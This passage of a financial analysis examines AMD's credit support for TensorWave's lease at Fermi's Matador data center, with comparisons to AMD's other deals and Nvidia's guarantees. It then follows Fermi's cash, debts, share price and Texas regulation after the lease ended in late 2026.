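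AMD competes for these sites with Nvidia, which has far more money. Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in its third quarter, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). Nvidia's profit was more than seven times AMD's data center sales, which also include ordinary server processors. Because electricity is scarce, a landlord who has it can choose among tenants, and TensorWave would struggle to outbid one whose rent Nvidia guaranteed.

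Supplying a data center's first chips may also bring AMD later orders. The landlord fits the cooling and power equipment to a particular kind of rack, and the tenant's customers adapt their software to the chips, so when the chips wear out, it is usually easiest to buy replacements from the same maker. In its July 2026 slides, AMD (2026) forecast that yearly sales of AI accelerators, a category that includes its Instinct chips, would grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. AMD has an interest in a high forecast, but if it believes anything close to that figure, it has good reason to take risks for a larger share of the market.

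Neoclouds are useful to AMD because they let developers rent its chips instead of buying them. VectorShift's summary of AMD's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 lists Crusoe, DigitalOcean, TensorWave and Vultr among the cloud companies adopting AMD's newer chips. The younger ones often need a financially stronger company, such as AMD, to back them when they lease space.

### Chip sales and the possible loss

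AMD's large contracts give a rough price for a gigawatt of its chips. Parameter reports that Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy 6 gigawatts for more than $100 billion over five years. That is at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt. AMD forecast a similar amount for its OpenAI contract, which is also for 6 gigawatts.

At that price, TensorWave would have spent about $3.7 billion to fill the first building if the contracts are measured in total facility power. If they are measured only in the power that reaches the computers, it would have spent about $2.9 billion on 171 megawatts of equipment. Both figures are well above the roughly $1.9 billion cost of the chips alone, probably because the large contracts also cover processors and networking.

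AMD's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 54 percent in the June quarter. At that margin, AMD would have made $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion in gross profit from the first set of chips. It might have made less, since AI racks may be less profitable than its other products.

The next table compares the lower figure with what AMD might have lost if TensorWave had stopped paying after five years. It shows how likely a default would have to be for AMD's expected loss to equal its profit. The last column covers the case in which AMD could have sold three quarters of the chips to someone else, so the guarantee brought in only a quarter of the sales.

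| What happens after a default | AMD's loss | Break-even chance, all sales new | Break-even chance, a quarter of sales new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tenant after one year at the old rent | $433 million | AMD gains even if default is certain | 89% |
| No new tenant, cap of two years' rent | $867 million | AMD gains even if default is certain | 44% |
| New tenant after one year at 70% of the old rent | $1.6 billion | 96% | 24% |
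| No new tenant, no cap | $4.3 billion | 36% | 9% |

The guarantee was a good bet for AMD on almost any terms if it created all the sales. But if AMD could have sold most of the chips elsewhere, an uncapped guarantee was a poor bet, because a young company could easily have a 9 percent chance of failing within five years.

Which case is closer depends on whether AMD is short of chips or of places to put them. ABI Research says AMD reserved capacity early at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its most advanced chips. If AMD had already sold every chip TSMC could make for it, another data center would have changed where the chips went but not how many AMD sold. AMD decided to rent data centers itself, which suggests that it expected a shortage of sites.

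The table leaves out a possible gain for AMD and a risk. TensorWave would probably have replaced its chips at least once during the lease, which could have brought AMD another few billion dollars in sales. But AMD would most likely have had to pay TensorWave's rent in a weak market, just as its own chip sales were falling.

### AMD's other deals

AMD had helped its customers in several ways before it signed with Fermi.

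| Date | Partner | What AMD provided | AMD's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Dilution |
| November 2025 | HUMAIN and Cisco | Investment in a joint venture | Losing the investment |
| February 2026 | Crusoe | Guarantee of a $300 million loan | Repaying the loan |
| February 2026 | Meta | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Dilution |
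| July 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion for Anthropic shares | Losing the investment |
| July 2026 | Core Scientific | 15-year leases on 377 MW and credit support for another 152 MW | Paying for unused space or another tenant's rent |
| October 2026 | Fermi | Credit support for 222 MW | Paying TensorWave's rent |

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI's warrant lets it buy AMD shares for one cent each. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to 27 June 2026, the warrant vests in stages as OpenAI buys chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares in each stage, and it has until October 2030 to do so. Meta's warrant works in much the same way and runs until February 2031.

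The warrants cost AMD no cash, but they could cost its shareholders a lot. Morningstar's *AMD*, a note on the Anthropic deal, estimated the fair value of an AMD share at $450. At that price, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $72 billion. That is $12 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI bought, more than the roughly $9 billion gross profit AMD would make on each. Existing shareholders could still gain overall, because AMD's share price must rise before OpenAI earns all the shares.

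The first charge for the warrants appeared in AMD's third-quarter accounts, as deliveries began. Colliander (2026) puts it at $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. If OpenAI and Meta earn and use their full warrants, together they will own about a sixth of AMD.

ABI Research argues that the warrants give AMD's customers more power but also align their interests with AMD's. If OpenAI buys few chips or AMD's share price stays low, OpenAI earns few shares and the warrants cost AMD's shareholders little. A guarantee carries the opposite risk, because it costs AMD the most when its customers are failing.

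In November 2025, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with the network equipment maker Cisco and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The three companies planned to install up to a gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts of AMD's MI450 chips. As a part owner, AMD can lose what it invests, but it can also share in any profit from the data centers.

AMD's guarantee for Crusoe, which moved from cryptocurrency into AI data centers, was closer to the Matador agreement but much smaller. Fintool reports that AMD backed a $300 million loan to Crusoe. Unlike a rent guarantee, a loan guarantee can make AMD liable for the whole unpaid balance soon after the borrower defaults, though the lender may also be able to seize equipment.

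AMD (2026) announced its agreement with the AI developer Anthropic on 22 July. Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts of chips would cost about $33 billion, so a $5 billion investment would equal roughly 15 percent of the sales. AMD would hold shares that could rise in value, but it would still be funding a customer that was about to spend far more on its products.

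Weeks later, AMD borrowed $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale, according to *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sale more than doubled its bond debt, which had been $3.25 billion at the end of June. AMD could easily afford this, but its guarantees and bonds both depend on AMD's credit rating, and a company that uses its rating to support others has to keep its own debts manageable.

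### AMD as a tenant

AMD took on a more direct obligation on 28 July, when it announced a partnership with Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner that now runs data centers. The first stage covered 529 megawatts on 15-year leases, and AMD itself would rent 377 megawatts in Texas and Oklahoma, according to Quartz (2026). W.Media's *AMD secures up to 2.5 GW of US data center capacity* (2026) lists the sites as Pecos and Hunt in Texas and Muskogee in Oklahoma.

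AMD wanted the Core Scientific space for its customers. The Stack's *AMD's $14 billion compute deal with Core Scientific is a lifeline* describes the aim as spurring demand for AMD's latest GPUs. If customers don't take the space, AMD still owes the rent. Core Scientific expected more than $14 billion from the first stage. If every megawatt costs the same, AMD's share would be about $10 billion, or $665 million a year.

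A cloud company that the partners did not name leased another 152 megawatts in Alabama and Georgia. Vaswani (2026), in *Core Scientific Signs $14B, 15-Year AI Infrastructure Deal With AMD*, says AMD provided credit support for this tenant. The source is a personal blog, but Quartz and W.Media also describe a separate cloud tenant. This deal is the closest known parallel to Matador because it involves a 15-year lease, a cloud company using AMD chips and credit support from AMD.

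AMD also received warrants for 30 million shares in the landlord, Core Scientific, of which 6.5 million vested when the leases were signed, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Lands $14 Billion AMD AI Data Center Deal*. The warrants let AMD share in the gain if its support makes Core Scientific more valuable.

The Core Scientific deal probably weakened Fermi's bargaining position. It gave AMD the right to expand to 2.5 gigawatts. Excluding the 529 megawatts already leased, that is almost nine times the size of TensorWave's first building. Core Scientific was also an established operator, unlike Fermi. Its rent comes to about $147 per kilowatt a month, compared with $163 at Matador, though the two companies may not count megawatts in the same way. AMD also had a third landlord in Texas, Riot Platforms, another Bitcoin mining company. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on Rockdale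 Land Acquisition*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a $1 billion data center lease between AMD and Riot.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger guarantee of $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, a data center campus under construction for OpenAI in Ohio. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. AMD may have had less need for such a promise at Matador, because TensorWave already used AMD's chips.

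Nvidia's guarantee was 16 times TensorWave's total rent of $6.5 billion at Matador, but a full AMD guarantee of that rent would have been larger relative to profit. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia's net income in the previous quarter was $59.7 billion, so its guarantee equaled 1.8 quarters of profit. AMD earned $2.3 billion in its June quarter, so a full guarantee would have equaled 2.8 quarters of profit.

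In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that OpenAI would get the guarantee only once its financing, land, power and computer purchases were under way. A condition like that would have been awkward for Fermi, which needed AMD's guarantee to get financing. Lenders can solve the problem by signing the loan and the guarantee on the same day, but the borrower must have everything else ready first.

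Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a far higher total for Nvidia. That total appears to include commitments to buy from suppliers, which carry a different risk from backing customers, so it is not comparable with AMD's guarantees.

Sirois (2026) argues in *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* that Nvidia and AMD face very different risks from financing their customers. AMD has relied more on its own shares for its largest customers, but its leases and its guarantees for cloud companies also expose it to cash losses in a downturn.

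### What AMD disclosed about its guarantees

At the end of June 2026, AMD could have owed up to $4.1 billion on guarantees of its commercial partners' data center leases. It reported that the guarantees ran for up to 15 years and usually required it to pay if the partner defaulted. This supports the view that AMD agreed to guarantee TensorWave's rent at Matador rather than Fermi's debts. AMD also reported that it might receive warrants in return for a guarantee, as it did from Core Scientific in a broader deal.

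OpenCapital, a financial data site, gives the same maximum of $4.1 billion for the first quarter. The figure therefore excludes the July support for Core Scientific's other tenant and the October agreement with Fermi.

AMD had other large obligations that its June balance sheet did not show as debts.

| Obligation | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed by the end of June but not yet started | $4.5 billion | Terms of 6 to 11 years |
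| Data center leases signed after June | $9.5 billion | Terms of up to 16 years, starting in 2027 and 2028 |
| Investments agreed after June | Up to $5.0 billion | Through fiscal 2028 |
| Purchases from suppliers and cloud companies | $30.3 billion | $17.4 billion of it due by the end of 2026 |

AMD's leases at Core Scientific are estimated at $10 billion, so they probably account for most of the $9.5 billion of new leases. Under US accounting rules, a tenant generally records a lease as a liability when it gains use of the property. Until then, it describes the commitment in the notes to its accounts.

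AMD's purchases include agreements to rent computing capacity from cloud companies for several years, either for its own use or to pass on to others. If those companies bought AMD's chips to provide that capacity, AMD is both their supplier and their customer. AMD did not give a separate amount for these contracts.

A guarantee has a small effect on the balance sheet for a different reason. AMD treats its lease guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays. It records them at fair value, roughly what another company would charge to take over the promise, and updates that value every quarter. Under the usual US rule for uncertain losses, such as lawsuits, a company instead records a liability once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount.

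That value can be far below the maximum payment. Suppose TensorWave had a 3 percent chance of defaulting each year for 15 years, and a default would cost AMD two years' rent, or $867 million. AMD's expected loss, discounted at 5 percent a year, would be about $220 million, or 3 percent of the $6.5 billion it had promised. If TensorWave's finances weakened, AMD would record a larger liability and a lower profit, even before TensorWave missed a payment.

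AMD did not publish the value it recorded for its guarantees, but its accounts show that it was at most $585 million in June. AMD includes the guarantees in "other long-term liabilities", which totaled $1,458 million. Uncertain tax bills made up $873 million of that, and the rest covered the guarantees and everything else. AMD had therefore recorded at most about 14 percent of the $4.1 billion it might have to pay. It described the guarantees' effect on its accounts as immaterial.

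### The charge of circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier provides money or credit to a customer that then buys its products. The supplier records the sale at once but may lose the money later if the customer fails. According to Fintool, critics worry that such deals inflate revenue while shifting risk.

Telecom equipment manufacturers also backed their customers around 2000, lending money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent, for example, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless network company that went bankrupt in 2001. When many such companies failed, the manufacturers lost the money they had lent and the customers who had been driving their sales. Used equipment from bankrupt companies also competed with the manufacturers' new products.

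At Matador, AMD would have guaranteed the rent of a company it partly owned, and that company would have filled the building with AMD's chips. AMD would have booked most of the first chip sales around 2027 and 2028, but it might have remained liable for the rent until about 2042. Its 2028 revenue would therefore have shown the benefit of the guarantee but little of its cost.

The Matador agreement was still less circular than Lucent's lending, because AMD was backing the rent and TensorWave would have needed other money to buy the chips. If banks or investors had provided that money without AMD's help, they would have judged for themselves that the business could work. The Crusoe loan guarantee and the Anthropic investment tied AMD's credit or cash more closely to the chip sales.

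Supporters of these deals say that demand for AI computing is real and that suppliers must help customers build fast enough to meet it. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told critics that companies have to "work together" to deal with a "violent change in supply and demand", according to Fintool. He has a stake in the argument because CoreWeave relies heavily on credit.

AMD's recent sales partly support him. Its data center revenue more than doubled in the June quarter, before OpenAI or Meta had earned any shares under their warrants. Kovar reports that AMD's sales of server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses also more than doubled in the third quarter. Those processors are a different product from the AI chips at Matador, but the growth shows that much of AMD's business does not depend on financing its customers. AMD's customers were not unusually slow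 to pay, either, and owed it $7.3 billion at the end of June, or about 57 days of sales.

AMD could also afford the guarantees it had disclosed. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $5.3 billion in cash, and it spent $1.2 billion on property and equipment. That left $4.1 billion in free cash flow, which matched the most it could have owed on its lease guarantees. AMD also held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments. Paying all of TensorWave's rent would have cost AMD $433 million a year, about 5 percent of its annual free cash flow at the first-half pace.

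But the total was growing quickly. If the other cloud tenant at Core Scientific pays the same rent per megawatt as AMD, a full guarantee of its lease would add about $4.0 billion. TensorWave's lease at Matador would have added as much as $6.5 billion, bringing the maximum total to about $14.6 billion. AMD has also promised $14 billion in rent on its own new leases. A downturn in AI spending could leave AMD with empty buildings and several failing tenants while its chip sales fell.

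Supporters can also point out that a data center keeps some value when its tenant fails, because another company could use the building and its power, perhaps with Nvidia's chips after some changes to the racks and cooling. This argument is stronger for sites near large cities than for Matador, where a new tenant would also depend on Fermi's power plants.

The most useful evidence would be who pays to use AMD's chips and where their money comes from. TensorWave's six-year contract with OpenAI shows demand from a major AI developer, but OpenAI can earn AMD shares by buying chips indirectly through approved companies. If TensorWave is one of them, AMD is paying for part of that demand with its own shares. Long contracts with customers that receive nothing from AMD would be better evidence, especially if the prices TensorWave charged for its chips covered its own rent and the cost of replacing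 them.

AMD could settle part of the argument by publishing the share of its AI chip revenue that comes from companies it guarantees, invests in or rents capacity from. If that share fell while sales grew, its support would look like temporary help for a new market. If guarantees grew faster than sales, AMD would be taking more risk per chip, as the telecom equipment makers did before their customers failed.

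## Money, construction and Texas rules after the agreement, October to December 2026

The TensorWave lease did not close by 31 October and ended within two weeks. ByteMaster reported the termination, and Nexithon Technologies supports that report, writing that the two companies separated earlier in November.

That left AMD with no TensorWave rent to guarantee. AMD could back another tenant at Matador, but it would have little reason to back one that used Nvidia's chips.

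The reason the lease failed is less clear. AMD had signed its agreement on 13 October, which should have removed the main obstacle to closing. Either AMD's promise had conditions that Fermi could not meet in 18 days, or another part of the closing failed, or Fermi found a tenant it preferred. ByteMaster reports that Fermi ended the lease, whereas Nexithon says only that the companies separated. Who ended it would matter if either company claimed damages, though a party that leaves after a missed closing date usually owes nothing unless it caused the delay.

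There is some evidence for another tenant. ByteMaster reported in a Russian headline that Fermi had received $200 million up front, which would be more than twice the cash Fermi held at the end of June. But on 5 December Cape Fear Advisors still knew of nothing firmer than the non-binding letter of intent. A payment already received would be a better sign than the $150 million that Fermi's first prospective tenant promised and then withdrew, unless Fermi had to return the payment if the lease talks failed.

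### Cash and debts

On 21 October, ten days before the lease was due to close, Fermi (2026) published a shareholder letter from its chief executive, Lee McIntire. The letter outlined a "disciplined capital strategy" for financing the company's "next chapter". It did not quickly lead to a construction loan, and more than six weeks later Cape Fear Advisors listed Matador among the AI projects whose financing still depended on an unmet condition.

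Investors had reason to worry about Fermi's cash before the lease ended. On the day of Fermi's August results, Bleeker (2026) wrote in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* that the clock on its cash was "ticking louder than the celebration". Fermi's cash fell by about $152 million in the second quarter even though its debt rose by $99 million, so it spent roughly $250 million. Its cash at the end of June and the proceeds of the July convertible notes totaled $474 million. At that rate, and without new loans, the money would have run out in late December.

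Fermi could make the money last longer by spending more slowly, as it told investors in May it would do if it had no tenant. Much of its earlier spending also went on turbines, which it buys only once. The estimate uses June figures, and Fermi's quarterly report, filed on 12 November, gives later ones.

Fermi's debts had also grown. It owed $520 million at the end of June, before it issued the notes. In its August results, Fermi said it had raised more than $431 million, which matches the full size of the notes offering, including the buyers' option. The two amounts total about $950 million. This debt would cost roughly $85 million to $110 million a year, using the effective rates that Cape Fear Advisors gives for the equipment loans and 5 percent for the notes. Fermi's cash interest payments would be somewhat lower, because effective rates include upfront fees.

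For its November quarterly report, Fermi also had to repeat May's test of whether it could stay in business for another year, this time to November 2027. In this test, a company may count only plans it will probably be able to carry out. An unsigned construction loan would rarely qualify, but a decision to postpone spending could.

The end of the lease also left Fermi without the tenant it needed to meet several deadlines.

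| Date | What Fermi needed | What could follow if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | Tenants for 400 MW, under the original terms of MUFG's loan | The bank's agent could start looking for other buyers for the three large turbines |
| 31 December 2026 | A lease of at least 200 MW, to get the university's notice to proceed | Fermi could not start building data centers |
| 31 December 2026 | A customer agreement approved by Keystone | Keystone could demand early repayment |

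A non-binding letter of intent would not normally be enough for any of the three. On 5 December, Fermi had 26 days to turn its letter into a lease or get more time from the university and Keystone.

Lenders often extend these deadlines in return for a fee or a higher interest rate. MUFG may have been under little pressure to act, since large turbines were scarce and it could probably recover most of its money by selling them later. But the turbines are worth more to Fermi at Matador than their resale price, because without them it has much less power to offer a tenant. Fermi also told investors in May that it could sell equipment to raise cash, which would also reduce the power it could offer.

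### What other borrowers had to offer

The loans that did close in late 2026 show what a lender might have asked of Fermi. On 4 December, SpaceX filed the terms of a lease for up to $51.3 billion of AI chips. SpaceX had to pay 15 percent of the cost first, according to Cape Fear Advisors, even though all three major agencies rate it investment grade. CoreWeave's August loan covered 70 percent of the cost of its chips, so the company had to find the other 30 percent.

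If a lender had asked Fermi for 15 percent of the cost of the first building and its power plant, Fermi would have needed $433 million to $533 million of its own money, about as much as it had after selling the notes. At 30 percent, it would have needed $866 million to $1.07 billion. Some of the turbines it had already bought could have counted toward its share, though other lenders had first claim on many of them.

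These borrowers also had to repay quickly. SpaceX pays off each part of its lease in 4.75 years, and CoreWeave's guaranteed loans run for about four and a half years. Lenders usually allow more time to repay loans for buildings, which last longer than chips. But a lender to Fermi would still have wanted a tenant whose contract lasted at least as long as the loan.

Core Scientific, which is also one of AMD's landlords, borrowed $925 million for 364 days. The loan's interest rate rises in three steps, and Core Scientific must use any fee from a departing tenant to repay the loan first. It can borrow another $200 million only while its market value is at least $3 billion, and Fermi's was less than a third of that on 10 November. Such a short loan would also have been risky for Fermi, which could not expect rent within a year.

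A loan can be delayed even when a chipmaker supports it. In Indonesia, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore in September but missed their October target for syndication, the sale of parts of the loan to other lenders. Nvidia had offered a contract covering ZanKore's unsold capacity, but the contract's terms were incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors groups Matador with ZanKore and other projects that were waiting for a supplier's promise, a letter of intent, an export license or new shareholders' money. A lender has to assess what it could collect if a project fails, and it cannot do that until the terms are settled.

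### The share price

Fermi's shares lost half their value within about three weeks of the AMD announcement, then partly recovered. The market values in the table assume 641 million shares, the number implied by the market value in *Fermi (NASDAQ:FRMI) Shares Down 7.2%* (Wallace, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | $3.16 | $2.03 billion |
| 3 November | about $2.04 | $1.31 billion |
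| 4 November | $1.82 | $1.17 billion |
| 5 November | $1.53 | $0.98 billion |
| 10 November | $1.54 | $0.99 billion |
| 20 November | $1.95 | $1.25 billion |
| 23 November | $2.10 | $1.35 billion |

Most of the fall probably came after 26 October. Earnings Feed's *FRMI*, a page that tracks the company's filings, lists a high of $3.02 for the four weeks to 23 November, only 4 percent below the mid-October level. The shares most likely reached that high in the last week of October, before they dropped to about $2. If so, McIntire's letter of 21 October did not cause the fall, because investors had already had several days to read it.

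In the days that followed, shareholders voted against keeping Fermi co-founder Rick Perry on the board (Goldenstein, 2026, *Rick Perry loses reelection to board of Fermi, the data center company*). A Fermi spokesperson said Perry could stay until shareholders elected a successor and could stand again. The vote embarrassed the board but did not immediately change who ran Fermi. The deadline for the TensorWave lease then passed on Saturday, 31 October, without the lease closing, and investors could not trade on that news until Monday, 2 November.

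Toby Neugebauer, whom the board had fired as chief executive in April, also sold shares that week. *Fermi (NASDAQ:FRMI) Shares Down 15.9% After Insider Selling* (Kearing, 2026) lists three sales: 2.56 million shares on 3 November at $2.04, 94,000 the next day at $1.99, and 5 million on 5 November at $1.52. He received about $13 million in total and still held at least 84.8 million shares, or 13 percent of the company.

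Neugebauer's selling can explain only part of the fall. The shares had lost about a third of their October value before the first of these sales. His 5 million shares were 12 percent of the 41.4 million that changed hands on 5 November. His average price that day was close to the closing price, which suggests that he made most of that day's sales after the price had dropped. A large block can still push a price down, especially if the seller accepts a discount to sell it quickly. But other investors probably had few details of the earlier sales at the time, because he reported all three days' trades in a single filing, made no earlier than 5 November.

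Wallace reports that insiders sold 12.1 million shares for $28.6 million in the three months to 10 November. Excluding Neugebauer's three sales, other insiders sold about 4.5 million shares at an average of $3.50, so they sold mostly before the worst of the fall. Five insiders sold another $5.3 million of shares on 19 November, according to Earnings Feed. When several executives sell on the same day, they have often just received shares as pay and need cash for the tax, so these sales may be weak evidence of what they thought of Fermi's prospects. The share price was also higher four days later.

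Dilution from shares Fermi had already issued is a poor explanation for the fall, because the total had risen only from about 638 million in May to 641 million. The July notes could not have diluted shareholders yet either, since their holders had no reason to exchange them for shares at $9.52 when the market price was below $4.

Investors had better reason to fear future dilution. At October's price of $3.16, Fermi would have had to issue 227 million to 437 million new shares to cover the shortfall left by a $2.17 billion loan. At $1.53, it would have needed 468 million to 903 million, compared with 641 million existing shares.

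The missed closing seems the most important possible cause, since $6.5 billion of rent and AMD's support both depended on the closing. But the board vote and the insider sales came within days of it, so its separate effect can't be determined from the price data. Analysts' targets don't help much either, since the average was still $16.86 on 10 November, 11 times the share price, although Cantor Fitzgerald had cut its target from $12 to $8 three days after the AMD announcement.

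It is also unclear why the shares recovered, rising 36 percent between 10 and 23 November, after the TensorWave lease had ended. The reported $200 million payment may have encouraged investors, as may Neugebauer's public call for a sale of the company, although nobody had announced a buyer or a price. At 7 a.m. on 23 November, Fermi filed a current report, the form US companies use to disclose important events between quarterly reports. Its shares closed 7.7 percent higher that day, but they had already risen from $1.54 to $1.95 before the filing.

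A buyer might have to pay up to $431 million in cash on top of the price of the shares, because convertible notes usually let their holders demand repayment when a company changes hands.

### TensorWave's contract with OpenAI

TensorWave found a large customer days after it lost the Matador site. Its contract with OpenAI, announced on 16 November, is for 457 megawatts over six years, and OpenAI will be the only user of the equipment. The 457 megawatts is the power that reaches the computers, so at a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, TensorWave would need about 594 megawatts of total facility power.

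Matador's first building would have provided only about 171 megawatts for computers, or 37 percent of the order. With both expansions, the campus could have offered TensorWave about 500 megawatts, enough for the whole order. But TensorWave would still have needed another site for the first deliveries. It promised OpenAI its first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, while rent at Matador was not due to start until around the end of September 2027.

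TensorWave has not said where the equipment will go. It says it has more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity under contract, but Nexithon points out that this is not the same as 2 gigawatts with signed leases, power and permits. Its publicly known sites are much smaller. In January it signed with the data center company TecFusions for 20 megawatts in Pennsylvania and Arizona.

The OpenAI contract would have given Matador's lenders some of the assurance they lacked in August, when TensorWave had no public customer large enough to pay the rent. But it would have left nine years of the 15-year lease without a customer. Rent for those years would come to $3.9 billion at the average rate, or $4.2 billion if the rent rose by 3 percent a year and still totaled $6.5 billion over the full lease.

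TensorWave would have had to cover that gap first. OpenAI would owe nothing after its six years, but TensorWave would still have owed Fermi, probably while buying new chips to attract its next customer. If TensorWave had failed, AMD would have had to pay up to the limit of its guarantee. A guarantee capped at two years' average rent, for example, would have covered $867 million, less than a quarter of the gap. Fermi and its lenders would have borne the rest unless they found another tenant.

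The lenders might have protected themselves by lending less. A $2.17 billion loan at 6.5 percent, repaid over 15 years, would still have about $1.5 billion outstanding after six years. If the lenders had required the same yearly payments to repay the debt within OpenAI's six years, Fermi could have borrowed only about $1.1 billion. Fermi would then have borne much of the risk before construction began, because it would have had to find another $1 billion elsewhere.

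This risk no longer applies to Matador because the lease has ended, but Fermi now has to replace all 15 years of TensorWave's rent. Fermi has also avoided relying on a tenant with a very demanding schedule. TensorWave, which has 225 employees and 35 megawatts of installed capacity, plans to operate more than 450 megawatts by early 2028. Any delay at its other sites could have left it short of money just as its rent at Matador began.

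### Construction and the late 2027 date

By early December, Fermi still lacked the signed lease it needed to start work on the data center itself. It also lacked the project financing that management had been waiting for before moving the turbines from Houston.

A new tenant could use almost all of the site work Fermi had finished by August, including the pipelines, the grid connection and the excavation for the turbines. The design of TensorWave's building would be harder to reuse, because Fermi had planned the cooling and electrical systems around one customer's needs.

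The late 2027 date came from the TensorWave lease, so Fermi no longer owed TensorWave a building by then. Fermi could still aim for that date with another tenant, but it had lost time. If it signed a new lease on 31 December and took the 11 months allowed in the TensorWave schedule, the first part would be ready at the end of November 2027.

That would be very fast for a company building its first data center. A new tenant would also want to settle its own design before work began, and Fermi would still need a loan. A powered shell would be quicker to build than a turnkey data center, but even with a shell, rent seems more likely to start in 2028 than in 2027.

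The power plant was less dependent on any one tenant. But on 5 December, Fermi had less than seven months to meet its target of 210 megawatts by 1 July 2027, probably too little time for a permanent gas plant. The utility's supply and the mobile turbines could come sooner, but Fermi would have little reason to pay for power that no customer was using.

### Texas rules on data centers

Texas began tightening its rules for large electricity users before Fermi signed TensorWave. Under Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, large new users seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid must pay for studies and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere. Grid operators can also cut their power in an emergency. The law generally applies to sites that would draw 75 megawatts or more, which would include a building the size of TensorWave's.

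Those connection rules do not apply to Matador because it is in the Southwest Power Pool, not ERCOT. Fermi's customers could still face power cuts, but under Fermi's interruptible contract with the utility rather than under this law.

Governor Greg Abbott increased the pressure on data centers with a directive in the summer of 2026. *Texas Is Sending a Clear Message on AI Infrastructure* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative opinion site HotAir, linked the directive to Fermi's behind-the-meter power and presented the company as "built for" the state's approach. The post takes a favorable view of Fermi's business model, but it is not evidence that the state has exempted Matador from anything.

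A governor's directive usually works through state agencies. Abbott appoints the heads of the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits. Outside a declared disaster, a directive alone generally cannot stop a private company from building. The agencies can use only the powers given to them by the legislature, whose next regular session begins on 12 January 2027.

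The effect on Matador would depend on what the agencies restrict. Limits on new ERCOT connections would not affect Matador directly and might help it by making sites outside ERCOT more attractive to tenants. Limits on every large connection in Texas could affect Fermi if it wanted more than the 200 megawatts it has already contracted. They would be less likely to disrupt the existing supply, whose lines are already in place.

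A rule requiring data centers to bring their own power would suit Fermi's plans, but Fermi would need to install its generators before it could benefit.

New limits on air pollution or water use could be more serious. Stricter air permitting would mainly threaten the second permit Fermi has applied for, since the existing one covers far more than a first tenant would need. Water limits could affect the first building too, if they applied to existing supplies from the Ogallala Aquifer.
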